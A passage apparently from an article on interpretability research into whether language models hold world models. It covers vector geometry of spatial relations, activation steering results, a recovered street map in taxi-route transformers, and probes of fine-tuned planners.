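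The study's geometric results may be more informative. In a coordinate system, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and "above and right" should be the sum of "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues tested both predictions in the full activation space and after projecting onto a few principal components. At layer 24, "above" and "below" were 63° away from being exact opposites in the full space and 12° away after projection. For "in front" and "behind", the figures were 84° and 6°. "Left" and "right" were close to opposite in both cases, at 15° and 5°.

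The results for combined relations were similar. On average, the vector for a combination such as "above and right" was 67° from the sum of its parts in the full space and 6° from it after projection. At 67°, the sum's direction accounts for only about 16% of the combined vector's squared length. The relations have a regular arrangement in a small part of the activation space, but most of each combined vector lies elsewhere. Even the regular part could come from the words themselves, because a sentence with both "above" and "right" would contain something close to the sum of their vectors.

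The researchers then added a direction such as "right" to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended word. All 100 attempts succeeded for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". These edits clearly influence the output, but pushing the activation towards the word "above" could make the model answer "above" without changing how it represents the objects' positions. As with birth years, a better test would ask a question whose answer is a name, such as which object is lower.

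### A correct map with incoherent routes

A model may behave as if it lacks an accurate representation of a state even when it has one and uses it. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, and the street map implied by the models' routes was incoherent. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined this result and found an accurate representation of the intersections and connecting streets inside such a model. Interventions showed that the model uses this map to navigate.

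The paper attributes the incoherent routes to the processes that locate the model on the map and guide it to its destination. One of these is a separate mechanism that the paper calls a compass. With the compass disabled, the model still made legal moves from one intersection to the next but became very bad at reaching distant destinations. Bad routes alone therefore can't show that the map is wrong.

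Some newer studies measure both a model's representations and its behaviour. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned to write plans. It uses linear probes to test whether the models track which facts are true at each step, and compares the probabilities the models assign to valid and invalid actions. The second test is harder than it may seem because the models' training plans contained only valid actions.
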